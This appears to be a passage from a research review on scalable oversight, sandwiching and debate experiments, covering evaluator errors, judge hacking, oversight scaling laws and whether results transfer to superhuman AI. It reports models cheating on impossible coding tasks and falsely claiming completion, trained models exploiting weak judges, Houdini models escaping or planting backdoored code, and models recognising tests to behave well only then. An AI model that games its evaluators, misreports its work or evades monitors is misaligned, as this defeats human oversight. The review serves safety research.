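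The experiment altered only one side at a time. If training taught both debaters the same techniques, the effects might partly cancel. Khan and colleagues found that more persuasive debaters made model judges more accurate, though the debaters in that study could use verified quotations. For the effects to cancel, the techniques would also have to be equally useful to both sides. A debater defending a false answer can choose whichever story is simplest, while an honest debater has to defend what happened.

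### Errors that come with expertise

Experts can overlook a good solution because they know another one too well. In 2008, Merim Bilalić, Peter McLeod and Fernand Gobet gave chess players positions with two winning methods, a familiar one and a better but less familiar one. The familiar method stopped many experts from finding the better one, and reduced their performance to about that of players three standard deviations weaker. In a related experiment, players said they were looking for alternatives, but their eyes kept returning to the squares involved in the familiar method.

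A novice who doesn't know the familiar method can't make this mistake. But the strongest players in the study were the least prone to it, so the mistake doesn't simply become more likely with expertise. The familiar solution reduced the experts' lead over novices, but they still beat most of them overall.

Mars proposes that a second kind of error occurs just outside an expert's field. An expert meets a problem that looks like familiar ones and uses the same vocabulary but works differently. It feels familiar, so nothing prompts the expert to slow down, and colleagues may defer to the expert's reputation. Mars predicts that experts will do worse than novices on such problems, especially when they must answer quickly and won't learn the outcome for a long time.

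The paper presents this theory without new data. The bridge players and accountants who struggled with changed rules fit it fairly well. But one of the works that Mars cites most often, a 1999 study by Pamela Hinds, tested how well experts predict the time novices need for a task, not how well they judge problems in a neighbouring field.

Experts also show little sign of general overconfidence about other fields. In *Experts' and Novices' Perception of Ignorance and Knowledge in Different Research Disciplines*, experts rated their knowledge outside their own discipline at 8.3% on average and novices rated theirs at 9.2%, a difference that could be due to chance. This result is compatible with Mars, whose experts fail to notice that they have left their field. For example, a cardiologist may admit to knowing no history but still misjudge a lung disease that looks like heart failure.

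Famous examples are poor evidence on this point, because people are more likely to notice an absurd belief when a Nobel laureate holds it. *The Nobel Disease* (2021) describes seven science laureates who embraced strange ideas, but acknowledges that nobody knows whether laureates are more prone to this than other scientists.

### Why training makes systematic error worse

An experiment that only counts errors treats a random mistake and a predictable one alike. Training doesn't. An evaluator's score for an answer has three parts:

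*score* = *Q* + *b* + *e*

An evaluator's rating of an answer can be written as *Q* + *b* + *e*, where *Q* is the answer's true quality, *b* is the evaluator's systematic error for answers of that kind, and *e* is random error that averages zero. Over many ratings, *e* cancels out, so random error makes training slower and more expensive but doesn't change what the model learns. Systematic error remains, and the model learns to maximise *Q* + *b* rather than *Q* alone.

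Suppose evaluator R gives the wrong verdict on 30% of answers at random. Evaluator S approves every answer containing impressive jargon, whether right or wrong, and judges 95% of other answers correctly. If half of the answers are right and 4% of all answers contain such jargon, R's accuracy is 70% and S's is about 93%, so anyone choosing between them on a test would choose S.

A model trained on R's verdicts always does better by being right, because R approves 70% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones, however they are worded. A model trained on S's verdicts earns the most by using jargon. Once it uses jargon in every answer, S approves everything, and the model gains nothing extra by being right. If half of the answers are still right, S's accuracy has fallen to 50%, while R's remains at 70%. A majority vote of nine independent evaluators like R would be about 90% accurate, but nine copies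 of S would all approve the same answers.

Real evaluators make both kinds of error, and random error can also do harm when ratings are scarce, because a model can learn from mistakes that happen to favor it. The example also assumes that the model finds the weakness. Liu and colleagues told their debaters which techniques to use and didn't test whether models would discover them through training. But training reinforces whatever raises the score, so outputs that exploit even a rare weakness can become common. AISI lists many possible sources of such weaknesses, including limited attention, reasoning flaws and moral blind spots.

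Matching an evaluator's accuracy to that of future experts therefore isn't enough for a sandwiching experiment. A novice and an expert who both accept 10% of wrong answers will train very different models if the novice accepts jargon and the expert accepts anything that resembles a familiar solution.

### Would repairing novices' errors help experts?

A method that strips jargon from a model's answers and hides which answer the model prefers might help non-experts a great deal. But removing jargon would not help neuroscientists who already ignore irrelevant talk of the brain, and neither step would stop a chess expert from fixating on a familiar plan. Similarly, in the physics sorting experiments, beginners attended to slopes and discs while experts looked for the physical law. If overseers of superhuman AI mainly make experts' errors, a method's success with novices is weak evidence that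 it will help those overseers.

The reply is that expertise protects people only on problems they can handle. Suppose someone combines their own judgement with an outside cue, such as a confident tone, according to how reliable each seems. The standard rule gives the cue a weight of:

*w* = *σ*²ₒ/(*σ*²ₒ + *σ*²꜀)

Here *σ*ₒ is the typical error in the person's own judgement and *σ*꜀ is the typical error they expect from the cue. If *σ*꜀ is 2, an expert whose own error is 1 gives the cue a weight of 20%. If the problem is so hard that the expert's own error rises to 4, the weight rises to 80%. An expert on a problem that hard would then behave like a novice on an ordinary problem, so novices would be good stand-ins for such experts.

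Some evidence fits this reply. The very experienced readers ignored false aneurysm findings but did badly on mammograms that came with wrong suggestions, perhaps because they were less sure of their own judgement on the second task. In *Uncertainty in experts' judgments exposes the vulnerability of research reporting anecdotes*, experts who judged anecdotes about animals' mental abilities did no better than laypeople.

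But the rule works only if experts notice that their own judgement has become unreliable, and Mars's theory is that they often don't. An expert who still feels sure will keep giving the cue little weight and make a confident mistake of another kind. The two accounts therefore lead to different predictions about problems beyond an expert's skill.

| Test | If experts fall back on surface cues | If experts keep their own kinds of error |
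|---|---|---|
| Add a misleading cue to an easy problem in the expert's field | Little effect | Little effect |
| Add the same cue to a problem beyond the expert's skill | Moves experts about as much as novices | Still has little effect on experts |
| Look at which wrong answers experts choose on the hard problem | The ones with the cue | The ones that resemble familiar solutions |
| Remove the cue | Helps novices and experts | Helps novices only |

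To run this test, researchers would need novices and proven experts to judge the same questions. Some questions should be within the experts' ability and some beyond it, and the cue should sometimes be on the right answer and sometimes on the wrong one. Hard questions need an answer key that doesn't depend on the experts, such as planted errors in proofs or outcomes that became known later. Some questions should also include a familiar but wrong solution, since otherwise experts couldn't make their characteristic mistake.

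If a cue moved novices by 8.6 points, as in Liu and colleagues' study, and didn't move experts at all, the experiment would need roughly 650 independent verdicts from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Hundreds of experts are hard to recruit, but a smaller number could each judge many questions if the analysis accounts for repeated verdicts from the same person.

Some failures may not depend on this dispute. AISI describes earlier debate trials with human participants in which dishonest debaters could win with arguments whose flaws were very hard to find. Such an argument can succeed without jargon or a familiar solution if it has more steps, or subtler ones, than the judge can check. Experts can check more than novices, but a sufficiently capable system could produce arguments that experts can't check either. A method that helps non-experts find such flaws in plainly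 written arguments on unfamiliar subjects would be more likely to help experts later than one that only protects people from jargon.

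## How large the skill gap should be

Evaluators in a sandwiching experiment have to be weaker than the model, but how much weaker is not fixed. In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Irving and Askell suspect that debate helps judges above a certain ability and harms those below it. If they are right, the size of the gap could decide the result of a debate experiment.

Debate will improve the decisions of judges who give up a bias once someone points it out, and of judges who can check facts but don't know which ones to check. But when judges accept anything that fits their existing beliefs and dismiss contrary evidence, debaters have a reason to reinforce those beliefs.

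Irving and Askell aren't sure that there is a single, sharp threshold. Debate may neither clearly help nor clearly harm across a wide range of judge ability, or the threshold may vary so much between questions that even strong judges fall below it on many of them.

The skill gap could also have an upper limit. When Kenton and colleagues hid no information from the judge in 2024, debate helped GPT-3.5 but not the weakest or strongest judge. The strongest judge was the same model as the debaters, so it had little to learn from them. Four judges are too few to establish a curve, but the benefit of debate may rise with the judge's ability and then fall as the gap closes.

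An experiment with one group of novices gives a single point on that curve. If novices score 55% alone and 60% with debate, debate might add five points for everybody, the threshold might lie just below this group, or a slightly weaker group might have gained more. A threshold in the middle of the group is even easier to miss. If debate raises the better half's scores by 10 points and lowers the other half's by 10, the average doesn't change and debate appears to have no effect.

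Researchers can detect this by splitting the group into better and worse judges afterwards, but only if they measured everyone's ability on separate questions. People who did badly on the unaided questions through bad luck will tend to improve on the next set, with or without a debate.

### A threshold for choosing between methods

Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, prove that a threshold exists for the narrower question of when debate does worse than a cooperative alternative. In this alternative, two models that disagree look for the exact source of their disagreement, and either may switch to the other's answer. If they then agree, the judge almost always accepts their answer. Otherwise, the judge picks one of their two answers. The theorem assumes that a judge with no ability picks at random, and that the models are honest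 and have a fairly good sense of when they are right.

A simplified version shows where the threshold comes from. Let *q* be the chance that the judge picks the right side of a disagreement, which is also the judge's accuracy with debate. Suppose 70% of cooperative discussions end in agreement and 80% of those agreements are correct. If the remaining disagreements are no harder to settle than the rest, the accuracy of the cooperative method is:

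0.56 + 0.3*q*

A judge with a *q* of 0.5 improves from 50% to 71% by switching to the cooperative method, while a judge with a *q* of 0.9 drops from 90% to 83%. The two methods are equally accurate when *q* is 0.8, which is also the share of agreements that are correct. The threshold therefore depends on the models as well as the judge, and more reliable models would raise it.

Jiang and colleagues tested both methods on three sets of expert-level questions, including GPQA and Humanity's Last Exam. Weaker models acting as judges averaged 62.1% with the cooperative method and 49.2% with debate. This fits the theorem but doesn't test Irving and Askell's conjecture, because the theorem's weakest judge guesses, while they worried that debaters could make a weak judge do worse than guessing. The cooperative method offers little protection if both models try to mislead the judge.

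### Success as a function of the gap

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to calculate how often oversight succeeds for a gap of a given size. They treated oversight as a game between a "Guard", who oversees, and a "Houdini", who tries to defeat the oversight. The calculation has four steps:

1. Up to 14 language models play both roles against each other, and the researchers record how often each Guard beats each Houdini.
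2. Each model gets two Elo ratings for the game, one as a Guard and one as a Houdini, chosen to fit those results. A model can be good at catching lies and bad at telling them.
3. The researchers take each model's rating on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two chatbots' answers, as a measure of its general ability.
4. They fit a curve that predicts each game rating from general ability.

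The curve has three parts. Below some level of general ability *g*₁, a model can't play the game at all, so its game rating stays at a minimum, *E*₁. Above *g*₁, the rating rises in a straight line with slope *α*:

*E* = *E*₁ + *α*(*g* − *g*₁)

Above a second level, *g*₂, the rating stops rising because the model already plays as well as anyone can. For example, two perfect players of noughts and crosses always draw. At the low end of skill, toddlers lose every game of chess, however bright they are.

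The researchers checked this shape with a counting game. Two players take turns adding between 1 and 4 to a running total, and whoever reaches 21 wins. The first player can always win by bringing the total to 1, then 6, 11 and 16. Each model wrote a program to play the game, and the programs' ratings roughly followed the three-part curve, with some exceptions among the weaker models. In the four oversight games, the researchers dropped the flat parts of the curve wherever a simpler line fitted well enough.

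| Game | What the Guard has to do | Guard's rating as general ability rises | Houdini's rating as general ability rises | Estimated success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Find the one hidden killer among six players | Rises faster than Houdini's | Rises | 13.5% |
| Debate | Pick the right answer after three rounds | Rises | Flat | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a fault hidden in a program | Nearly flat | Rises steeply | 10.0% |
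| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping a fictional company | Rises | Mostly flat | 9.4% |

The 51.7% in the last column is barely better than guessing, because a judge who picks a side at random wins half of the debates. In the other games, random play almost never wins. The success rates in this column are for a 400-point gap, but the models' ratings ran from 1103 to 1377, a range of only 274 points, so the rates extend the fitted lines well beyond the data.

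Engels and colleagues also describe a chain of overseers. A trusted weak model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the trusted overseer of the next, and every step has to succeed. They calculated the best number of steps for each game.

Dividing a large gap into smaller ones helps only in games that favour the overseer. For example, suppose both ratings rise point for point with general ability, and a Guard is 400 points better at the game than a Houdini of equal general ability. Against a Houdini with 400 points more general ability, a single step succeeds half the time. With one model in between, each of the two steps succeeds 76% of the time, and both succeed 58% of the time. Adding a third step lowers the total to 56%. But if Guards and Houdinis of equal general ability are evenly matched, adding a model in between lowers the chance of success from 9% to 6%.

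An experimenter can learn more from the slopes than from the success rates. In Debate and Wargames, the Houdini's general ability made almost no difference, so a 200-point gap with a strong Guard isn't equivalent to one with a weak Guard. In Backdoor Code, the Houdini's ability mattered mainly because stronger models wrote more backdoors that worked. Their working backdoors were no harder to spot than those of weaker models. The choice of questions also matters. Judges' ratings rose with general ability on three of the four sets of debate questions but stayed mostly flat on the fourth, though each set had only 20 questions.

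Nobody has shown that these curves hold outside such games. The models playing Houdini were told to deceive but had not been trained to do it. Playing an AI that escapes is also much easier than escaping. Chatbot Arena ratings partly measure which style of answer people like.

The curves may also fit people badly. A single measure of general ability works reasonably well for language models, which tend to improve at many tasks together, but human expertise seldom transfers between fields. Researchers could skip general ability and rate people directly as Guards by having them judge debates between the same models. About 100 evenly matched debates would give a person's Guard rating to within 70 points either way (a 95% interval). This would show how people compare with the model judges, but not whether their ratings change in the same way as debaters get stronger.

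### The evaluator's ability or the gap

Irving and Askell feared that debaters would learn a particular judge's weaknesses, which they can't do in a fixed set of games. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) did train a model against a fixed judge. They trained a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash on mathematics problems, with the smaller Flash Lite judging without access to the correct answers. When the model simply submitted solutions, it learned to get wrong ones approved, and its accuracy peaked and then fell.

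With a critic trained to argue against each solution, the judge stayed about as reliable as it was at the start. The model's accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without the critic and 77.3% when the reward was based on the correct answers. Accuracy also held up over further training. This matters more than the two extra points because developers without an answer key wouldn't know when to stop training.

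The threshold, if there is one, depends on the debate's rules as well as the judge's ability. Weakening the judge further led the model to exploit it sooner, but letting the model answer the critic in a second round made up for this. In early runs without a word limit, the critic won almost every time by writing at length, because the judge favoured long arguments. The same judge could therefore benefit from debate under one set of rules and be exploited under another, so a study that reports only the judge's ability doesn't give enough information to locate the threshold.

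Weakening the judge both lowers its ability and widens the gap, so this experiment can't show which of the two sped up the exploitation. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, tried to separate these effects by training two small models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, against judges of various sizes. The models solved grade-school math problems and were rewarded according to the judge's confidence that their final answer was right. As before, the judge didn't see the correct answer.

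Wang measured a judge's ability by its AUC, the chance that it scores a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one. The depth of exploitation is roughly the share of wrong answers that the judge would have rejected at first but accepts late in training. If the skill gap determines how quickly exploitation develops, a judge with a larger lead over the trained model should take longer to exploit. Two planned comparisons tested this.

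| Comparison | Trained model | Judge | Judge's size relative to the model | Judge's AUC | Steps until half exploited | Depth late in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.5B | 3B | 6.3 times | 0.84 | 26 | 82% |
| First | 1.5B | 7B | 4.9 times | 0.87 | 90 | 41% |
| Second | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3.1 times | 0.74 | 19 | 98% |
| Second | 1.5B | 3B | 2.0 times | 0.81 | 37 | 65% |

Both comparisons came out opposite to the prediction. In each, the less able judge had the larger lead, and it gave in sooner and more completely. Wang chose the comparisons after running the 1.5B and 7B judges but before running the 3B one, so the prediction was only partly blind.

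Across all 12 combinations of model and judge, depth correlated with the judge's ability (−0.69, 95% interval −0.94 to −0.14). Its correlation with the gap was weaker (−0.30) and could be due to chance, as could the difference between the two correlations. Wang calculated the gap by subtracting a fixed amount for each trained model from the judge's ability. With only two trained models, the gap and the judge's ability mostly rise and fall together, and 12 combinations are too few to tell which is more closely related to depth.

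All but one of the judges were at least as large as the model they judged, which is a bigger problem for sandwiching. The smaller judge had 0.6 billion parameters against the model's 1.5 billion, but it solved almost as many problems (58.5% against 61%) and came from a different family of models. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about judges that are clearly weaker than the model, which is the case that matters for superhuman AI.

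Its results suggest that size can be a misleading measure of ability. Among judges with 7 to 8 billion parameters, the depth of exploitation was 37% for a Qwen model, 67% for a Llama model and 85% for an OLMo-2 model. The errors the judges missed were often very simple. In one solution that the 7B Qwen judge accepted, the trained model worked out correctly that three people had drawn 5, 8 and 28 pictures, then gave the total as 31 instead of 41.

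Elasky and colleagues' programming debates support the same conclusion, since two judges trailed their stronger models by almost the same margin but only one benefited. The gap alone is a poor summary of an experiment. Researchers should report the evaluator's ability and the model's ability separately.

### Chess players taking advice

Chess ratings put adviser and advisee on the same scale, so chess is a natural choice for varying the skill gap in experiments with people. The evidence so far is thin, with results from only two games in the small trial where one honest and two deceptive advisers advised a player against a computer. In the first game, the player was rated several hundred points below the advisers and won, but afterwards thought it 70% likely that one of the deceivers was the honest adviser. In the second, a near-beginner with stronger advisers lost after following a deceiver's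 suggestion at the decisive moment.

Two games can't show whether this happened because advice stops helping once the skill gap is wide enough, as debate's critics might argue. In the second game, the honest adviser could explain general ideas but not long sequences of moves, and the deceivers could appeal to general ideas just as easily. But the beginner also misread chess notation, ran short of time and thought there was only one liar.

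A much larger experiment varied the players' ability but involved no deception. Bouacida, Foucart and Jalloul (2025) recruited 102 players at tournaments in Lebanon for *When Expert Advice Fails to Reduce the Productivity Gap*. Each player judged 20 positions, choosing from four options for which side stood better and by how much. After every ten positions, they saw another person's answers and could revise their own. One adviser was an International Master rated 2,335, who got 75% right. The other was a casual player who got 15% right, worse than guessing.

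With the master's answers, the higher-rated half of the players improved from 41.2% to 50.8% and the lower-rated half from 32.9% to 42.5%. Both groups gained 9.6 points, although the weaker players started further behind the master. Copying every answer would have given them 75%, but players in both groups ignored much of the good advice. Even when they knew the advice came from the master, players who had initially disagreed with it switched only about 40% of the time.

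Bouacida and colleagues found no evidence that players who didn't know which adviser they had could tell good advice from bad. The advisers gave answers without reasons, so these players had little basis for judging them. The experiment therefore shows how much people defer to an opinion, not how well they judge an argument. The weak adviser also made mistakes but wasn't trying to mislead anyone.

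The equal gains are evidence against a large difference between weaker and stronger players in this range, but a moderate one could have gone undetected. The chess players were also stubborn, while Recchia and colleagues' participants trusted a model too much. This may be because the chess players had to commit to an answer before they saw the advice. An experimenter who compares groups of different ability should use the same order for all of them, since the order could affect the result more than the skill gap does.

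### Crossing evaluators with models

A better experiment would vary both the AI's skill and the human evaluators' skill. *When Do Humans Heed AI Agents' Advice?* (Dunning, Fischhoff and Davis, 2024), a study of how people use AI, varied the AI's skill, whether people playing Connect Four received its recommendations, and how the recommendations appeared. An oversight experiment would also need evaluators at several skill levels.

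In chess, for example, the evaluators might have ratings of about 1,000, 1,400 and 1,800, and the advisers might be chess programs that the researchers have limited to 1,800, 2,200 and 2,600. Each cell of the table gives the gap in rating points.

| Evaluator's rating | Adviser at 1,800 | Adviser at 2,200 | Adviser at 2,600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 800 | 1,200 | 1,600 |
| 1,400 | 400 | 800 | 1,200 |
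| 1,800 | 0 | 400 | 800 |

In every cell, some evaluators judge the program's recommendation with the help of a debate and others judge it without. The difference in their accuracy is the benefit of debate for that combination. Competing theories predict different patterns:

- If only the gap matters, the benefit should be the same in all three cells with a gap of 800.
- If only the evaluator's ability matters, it should be the same all the way along each row.
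- If there is a fixed threshold of ability, debate should harm everyone in the top row, say, and help everyone below it.
- If the threshold rises with the strength of the model, the harm should start in the top right corner and spread down and to the left as advisers improve.

The last pattern would be the most worrying for the target setting, because evaluators who cope well today would later fall below the threshold even if their skill stayed the same. Wang's two trained models show why each side needs at least three levels. With only two levels, researchers also couldn't detect a benefit that rises and then falls.

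Evaluators in the comparison group without debate should still see the program's recommendation. If they don't, the experiment can't separate the benefit of the debate from the benefit of knowing a strong player's opinion. Stronger programs are also right more often, so the researchers should use the same positions for every program and make the recommendation wrong in half of them. Otherwise, an evaluator who always agrees will score higher as the program improves.

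Debaters should practise against judges as skilled as those they will face in the experiment. A debater trained to persuade strong players may never have learned what fools a weak one, and the experiment would then understate the harm to weak evaluators. Training against people is expensive, but researchers could instead generate many versions of each argument and keep the one that a model imitating the intended judges rates most convincing. Khan and colleagues similarly used a model's verdicts to select arguments.

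For tasks without ratings, researchers can test people beforehand to group them by skill, and use models of different sizes from one family to vary the AI's skill. The judges in Wang's study varied a lot between model families, so researchers should repeat at least part of the experiment with a second family.

### How many judgments this takes

The usual formula for the number of judgments per group, when comparing two groups with accuracies *p*₁ and *p*₂, is:

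*n* = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)]/(*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

The 7.85 corresponds to an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level. Telling 60% from 70% requires an *n* of 7.85 × (0.24 + 0.21)/0.01, or about 350. Halving the difference roughly quadruples *n*, so telling 60% from 65% requires almost 1,500. Bouacida and colleagues had 1,020 judgments in each group of their main comparison, which is enough by the same formula to tell 38.4% from 44.5%.

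The chess grid has nine cells with two groups each, so at 350 judgments per group it needs 6,300 judgments. If each takes 20 minutes, as in Recchia and colleagues' experiment with freelancers, that is 2,100 hours of paid work. Skilled players or doctors cost far more than casual participants.

Even this isn't enough to compare the benefit of debate between cells. Each benefit is a difference between two groups, so comparing two benefits combines the random error of four groups. Suppose debate raises accuracy from 60% to 70% in one cell and leaves it at 60% in another. Detecting that contrast takes about 730 judgments per group, or roughly 13,000 for the whole grid. Detecting only the average benefit across all nine cells takes about 40 per group. A study large enough to show that debate works on average can therefore be far too small to find the people it harms.

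These figures assume that every judgment is independent. In practice each person answers several questions, and a person who is good at one is usually good at the next. If each evaluator makes *m* judgments and the correlation between them is *r*, the required number grows by a factor of:

1 + (*m* − 1)*r*

If each person makes 20 judgments and the correlation between judgments by the same person is 0.05, the number of judgments needed rises by a factor of 1.95, from 350 to about 680, which takes 34 people. Having the same people judge some questions with debate and others without it avoids much of this increase, because their general ability then cancels out of the comparison.

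The first experiment could be smaller than the full grid, because Irving and Askell's conjecture predicts harm on one side of the threshold and benefit on the other, which is a bigger contrast than some benefit against none. Suppose debate lowers weak evaluators' accuracy from 55% to 45% and raises strong evaluators' accuracy from 65% to 75%. About 180 judgments in each of four groups would show that the effects differ, but showing that debate harms weak evaluators takes about 390 in each of the two weak groups. Four groups of 390 would take 520 hours at 20 minutes a judgment, a quarter of the time needed for the smaller version of the full grid.

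Researchers could therefore begin with the weakest and strongest evaluators who understand the task, and have both groups face the same strong model. They could also use model evaluators to test every combination of evaluator and model strength cheaply, which would suggest where the effect might change from harm to benefit. If the weakest and strongest people differ as the model results suggest, the next human evaluators should come from the levels in between. If both groups benefit equally, the money is better spent on a stronger model or on debaters with more practice, since the threshold may lie beyond the skill gaps tested so far.

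## When a result carries over to superhuman AI

Suppose a method of oversight helps non-experts in every field where researchers try it. To conclude that it will also help experts oversee superhuman AI, they need three premises:

- The experts will fail in much the same ways as the non-experts did.
- The superhuman system will exploit those failures in much the same ways as the experimental model did.
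- The method works through a mechanism that exists in both situations.

An experiment can support one of these without giving evidence about the others. For example, novices and experts might both trust long answers, but a model that nobody has trained to persuade may never have learned to take advantage of this.

### Whether evaluators fail in similar ways

Nobody yet knows whether experts make the same mistakes as novices when a problem is too hard for them. If they mainly make different ones, experiments with novices won't have tested whether the method can correct them.

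Bowkis and colleagues warn that AI systems may also make errors that no human would, so reviewers may not look for them. In their example, an AI doing research writes a test of whether another model is secretly pursuing its own goals, and names the file "scheming_test.py", which reveals to the model that it is being tested. A reviewer could fix this in seconds, but only if they thought to check file names. An experiment that uses a model's own errors might include a mistake like this, but one that uses errors planted by people probably wouldn't.

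Working conditions will differ too. In many debate experiments, the evaluator knows that one of two answers is wrong. AISI notes that someone auditing an AI system may see a long stream of work that is nearly all fine, which makes it hard to stay alert for a rare failure. There will also be much more to check. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* found no research on how people could keep up with everything that automated AI researchers would produce. Researchers could test whether a result holds under these conditions by making wrong answers rare and the workload heavy, then measuring how much of the method's benefit remains.

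### Whether the model exploits them in similar ways

In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Irving and Askell say that a debate experiment should test whether the winning strategy is honest. If researchers pick debaters at random, dishonest debaters may lose only because they lack practice. It would be better evidence if stronger debaters, or debaters trained for longer, found no new ways to mislead the judge.

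A method that stops the first trick debaters discover may not stop the next, which gives some reason to doubt that a result will carry over to superhuman AI. AISI describes debate trials from 2020 in which dishonest debaters won by using ambiguous language. Researchers proposed cross-examination as a remedy, but dishonest debaters could also win with arguments whose flaws were very hard to find.

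Current models already cheat on some hard tasks. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' own tests on impossible coding tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time by default and GPT-5.5 falsely said it had finished in 29% of samples. Reviewers can catch many such errors fairly easily. But if developers train a model on reviewers' approval, the errors that survive will tend to be the ones reviewers miss.

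Suppose a model makes 100 errors, 80 obvious and 20 subtle. Reviewers catch 90% of the obvious ones and 10% of the subtle ones, or 74 in total. Training then removes every obvious error and leaves the subtle ones. The same reviewers now catch only 2 of the remaining 20. Their success rate has fallen from 74% to 10%, although they are as skilled as before. Fewer errors go uncaught, 18 instead of 26, but anyone who still relied on the 74% would badly overestimate the share of errors the reviewers catch.

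### Whether the same mechanism is at work

A method can succeed in many fields for a reason the researchers didn't intend. In an early example, *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)* by Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023) studied reward models, which pick which of two responses better follows an instruction. One model trained on Python programming tasks picked the better response for 84% of US history questions. It seemed to have learned to recognise good answers in general.

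Tests designed to catch other explanations suggested otherwise. When an instruction mentioned a reward for answering wrongly, such as $100 or a free personal trainer, reward models often preferred the wrong answer. They had apparently learned to favour responses that resembled ordinary internet text, which were usually the good ones. Clymer and colleagues then collected the 15 hardest of their 69 tests. On these, techniques that used the models' internal representations beat ordinary training on average, but on 6 of them they matched guessing or did worse.

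Those models are now old, and no people took part as evaluators. But Canavan and colleagues found a similar problem in 2026 when some feature of a text stood out more than its truth. Success in subjects as different as programming and history is weak evidence if the same misleading cue works in both. Researchers learn more from fields where the intended mechanism and the likely alternatives predict different results.

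Researchers can also remove the suspected mechanism and see whether the benefit disappears. When Khan and colleagues removed verified quotations from their debates, the model judges became less accurate. To the extent that debate works through quotations, it should help with a superhuman system's claims about documents, but not with reasoning that has no text to quote.

Debate can expose a single false step in a chain of deductions, but some tasks may have no such step to expose. Bowkis and colleagues argue that judging whether an AI system is safe means combining many uncertain pieces of evidence. Suppose ten papers each suggest that a system is safe, and each has a 20% chance of being misleading. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten mislead is about one in ten million. If all ten rest on one assumption that has a 20% chance of being false, the chance is 20%. Every paper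 could be correct about its own experiment, so a debater might find no false step to point to. Debates about short stories don't test whether a judge can weigh evidence whose errors may be linked in this way.

Experiments can also lack a mechanism that the real situation would have. According to AISI, cross-examination uses snapshots of a debater's earlier mental state, which experiments with human debaters can't fully reproduce. Those experiments might therefore underestimate how well the method works with AI debaters.

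### Yudkowsky's and Hubinger's objections

In March 2021, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Evan Hubinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, commented on a draft of Cotra's proposal. Yudkowsky was more positive than Cotra had expected, but he had more hope for work on what happens inside a model than for training it from the outside. GPT-3 clearly contained medical knowledge, yet nobody knew where it was or how to make the model use it. Yudkowsky thought that if people understood superhuman AI as poorly as they understood GPT-3, it would kill everyone. Cotra was interested in work on models' internals but doubted that existing tools would work on a model whose concepts people don't share.

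Yudkowsky saw sandwiching as the separate problem of how to use a system that is good at finding convincing outputs without letting it fool people. He said researchers could try to build a system that doesn't fool gullible people, and have less gullible people check the result. He added that the system must not be capable enough to fool the checkers too, and that the researchers must not try too many times. Cotra replied that there was room for both kinds of work, and that sandwiching had a concrete goal and made progress easy to recognise.

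The condition about repeated attempts applies to Bowman and colleagues' protocol, in which researchers revise their method after each assessment by the experts. After enough revisions, the method may work for those experts and questions but few others. Researchers can guard against this by setting aside some fields and using them only once, after the method is final.

Yudkowsky's most serious warning was about Cotra's hope that methods working just below human level will keep working just above it. An experiment might succeed only because the AI can't yet model human psychology in detail, or because training put little pressure on it to find weaknesses. A powerful AI might also change its environment until it no longer resembles the one in the experiment. Yudkowsky wanted researchers to list all such conditions whenever they reported a success.

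Cotra's proposal suggests some checks for models that surpass the best humans. If a model picks stocks better than any analyst, for instance, researchers could compare a version trained by analysts with one trained by ordinary people, giving both groups the same AI assistance. They could also compare a model trained on people's judgements with one trained on which stocks later rose. Cotra acknowledged that checking outcomes would eventually stop working too, because an advanced system could tamper with the cameras and sensors that record them. None of these checks shows what happens once a model understands its evaluators much better than before.

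The proposal also admits that it has no specific answer to a "treacherous turn", in which a model behaves well while it knows it is in training and causes harm later. Hubinger thought that it is already too late once a model is actively trying to trick the tools for inspecting it, so researchers should use those tools to improve training and avoid producing such a model. Cotra found this encouraging. The proposal argues that milder forms of treachery will probably appear first, giving researchers a chance to study them, and that much of the risk from AI comes from more ordinary failures. But a model may recognise a test and behave well only during it. Bowkis and colleagues point out that models can tell who wrote a text from subtle clues, so a model could recognise a test from details that a human reviewer wouldn't check.

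Hubinger's main objection was that getting good medical advice out of GPT-3 would take a lot of work specific to medicine, which would teach researchers little about alignment. He wanted people to work on making models answer truthfully instead. Cotra replied that usefulness was only a sign that researchers had chosen a hard enough problem. She said a project about honesty might just correct mistakes that people can easily spot, when the interesting challenge was to get a model to do better than its supervisors. Hubinger hadn't considered this and then viewed the proposal more favourably, though he still expected some effort to be wasted on product engineering.

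Researchers can test for Hubinger's problem by trying the unchanged method in a new field, where adjustments made for medicine shouldn't help. Yudkowsky's warning is harder to test, because success with weaker models, in any number of fields, doesn't show what a much stronger model would do.

### Whether good judges are good in every field

Irving and Askell ask whether the ability to judge debates carries over from one field to another. If it doesn't, judges who do well on questions with known answers may do badly on the unfamiliar arguments of a superhuman system. The available evidence is indirect because it comes from other kinds of judgement.

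The most encouraging evidence is about superforecasters, who had predicted world events on too many topics for any of them to be an expert in all of them. In *How generalizable is good judgment?* (2017), Mellers, Baker and colleagues gave superforecasters, ordinary forecasters and undergraduates other tests of judgement, such as interpreting words like "likely" and solving probability problems. The superforecasters came first or tied for first on every kind of test. On a problem about HIV testing, 78% of them answered correctly, compared with 49% of ordinary forecasters and 44% of undergraduates.

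These groups differed in more than forecasting skill. Superforecasters were more intelligent than the average forecaster and had worked in teams, while the ordinary forecasters in the study had worked alone and without training in probability. On the probability problems, superforecasters who got the answer wrong were usually as far off as everyone else. More superforecasters may simply have known the relevant formula, which people can learn without necessarily having good general judgement.

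Across everyone tested, scores on the different kinds of test were only weakly correlated, from 0.08 to 0.39 with an average of 0.20. If judging ability in two fields had a correlation of 0.20, judges in the top tenth in one field would average about a third of a standard deviation above the mean in the other. The true correlations may be higher, since short tests measure ability imprecisely.

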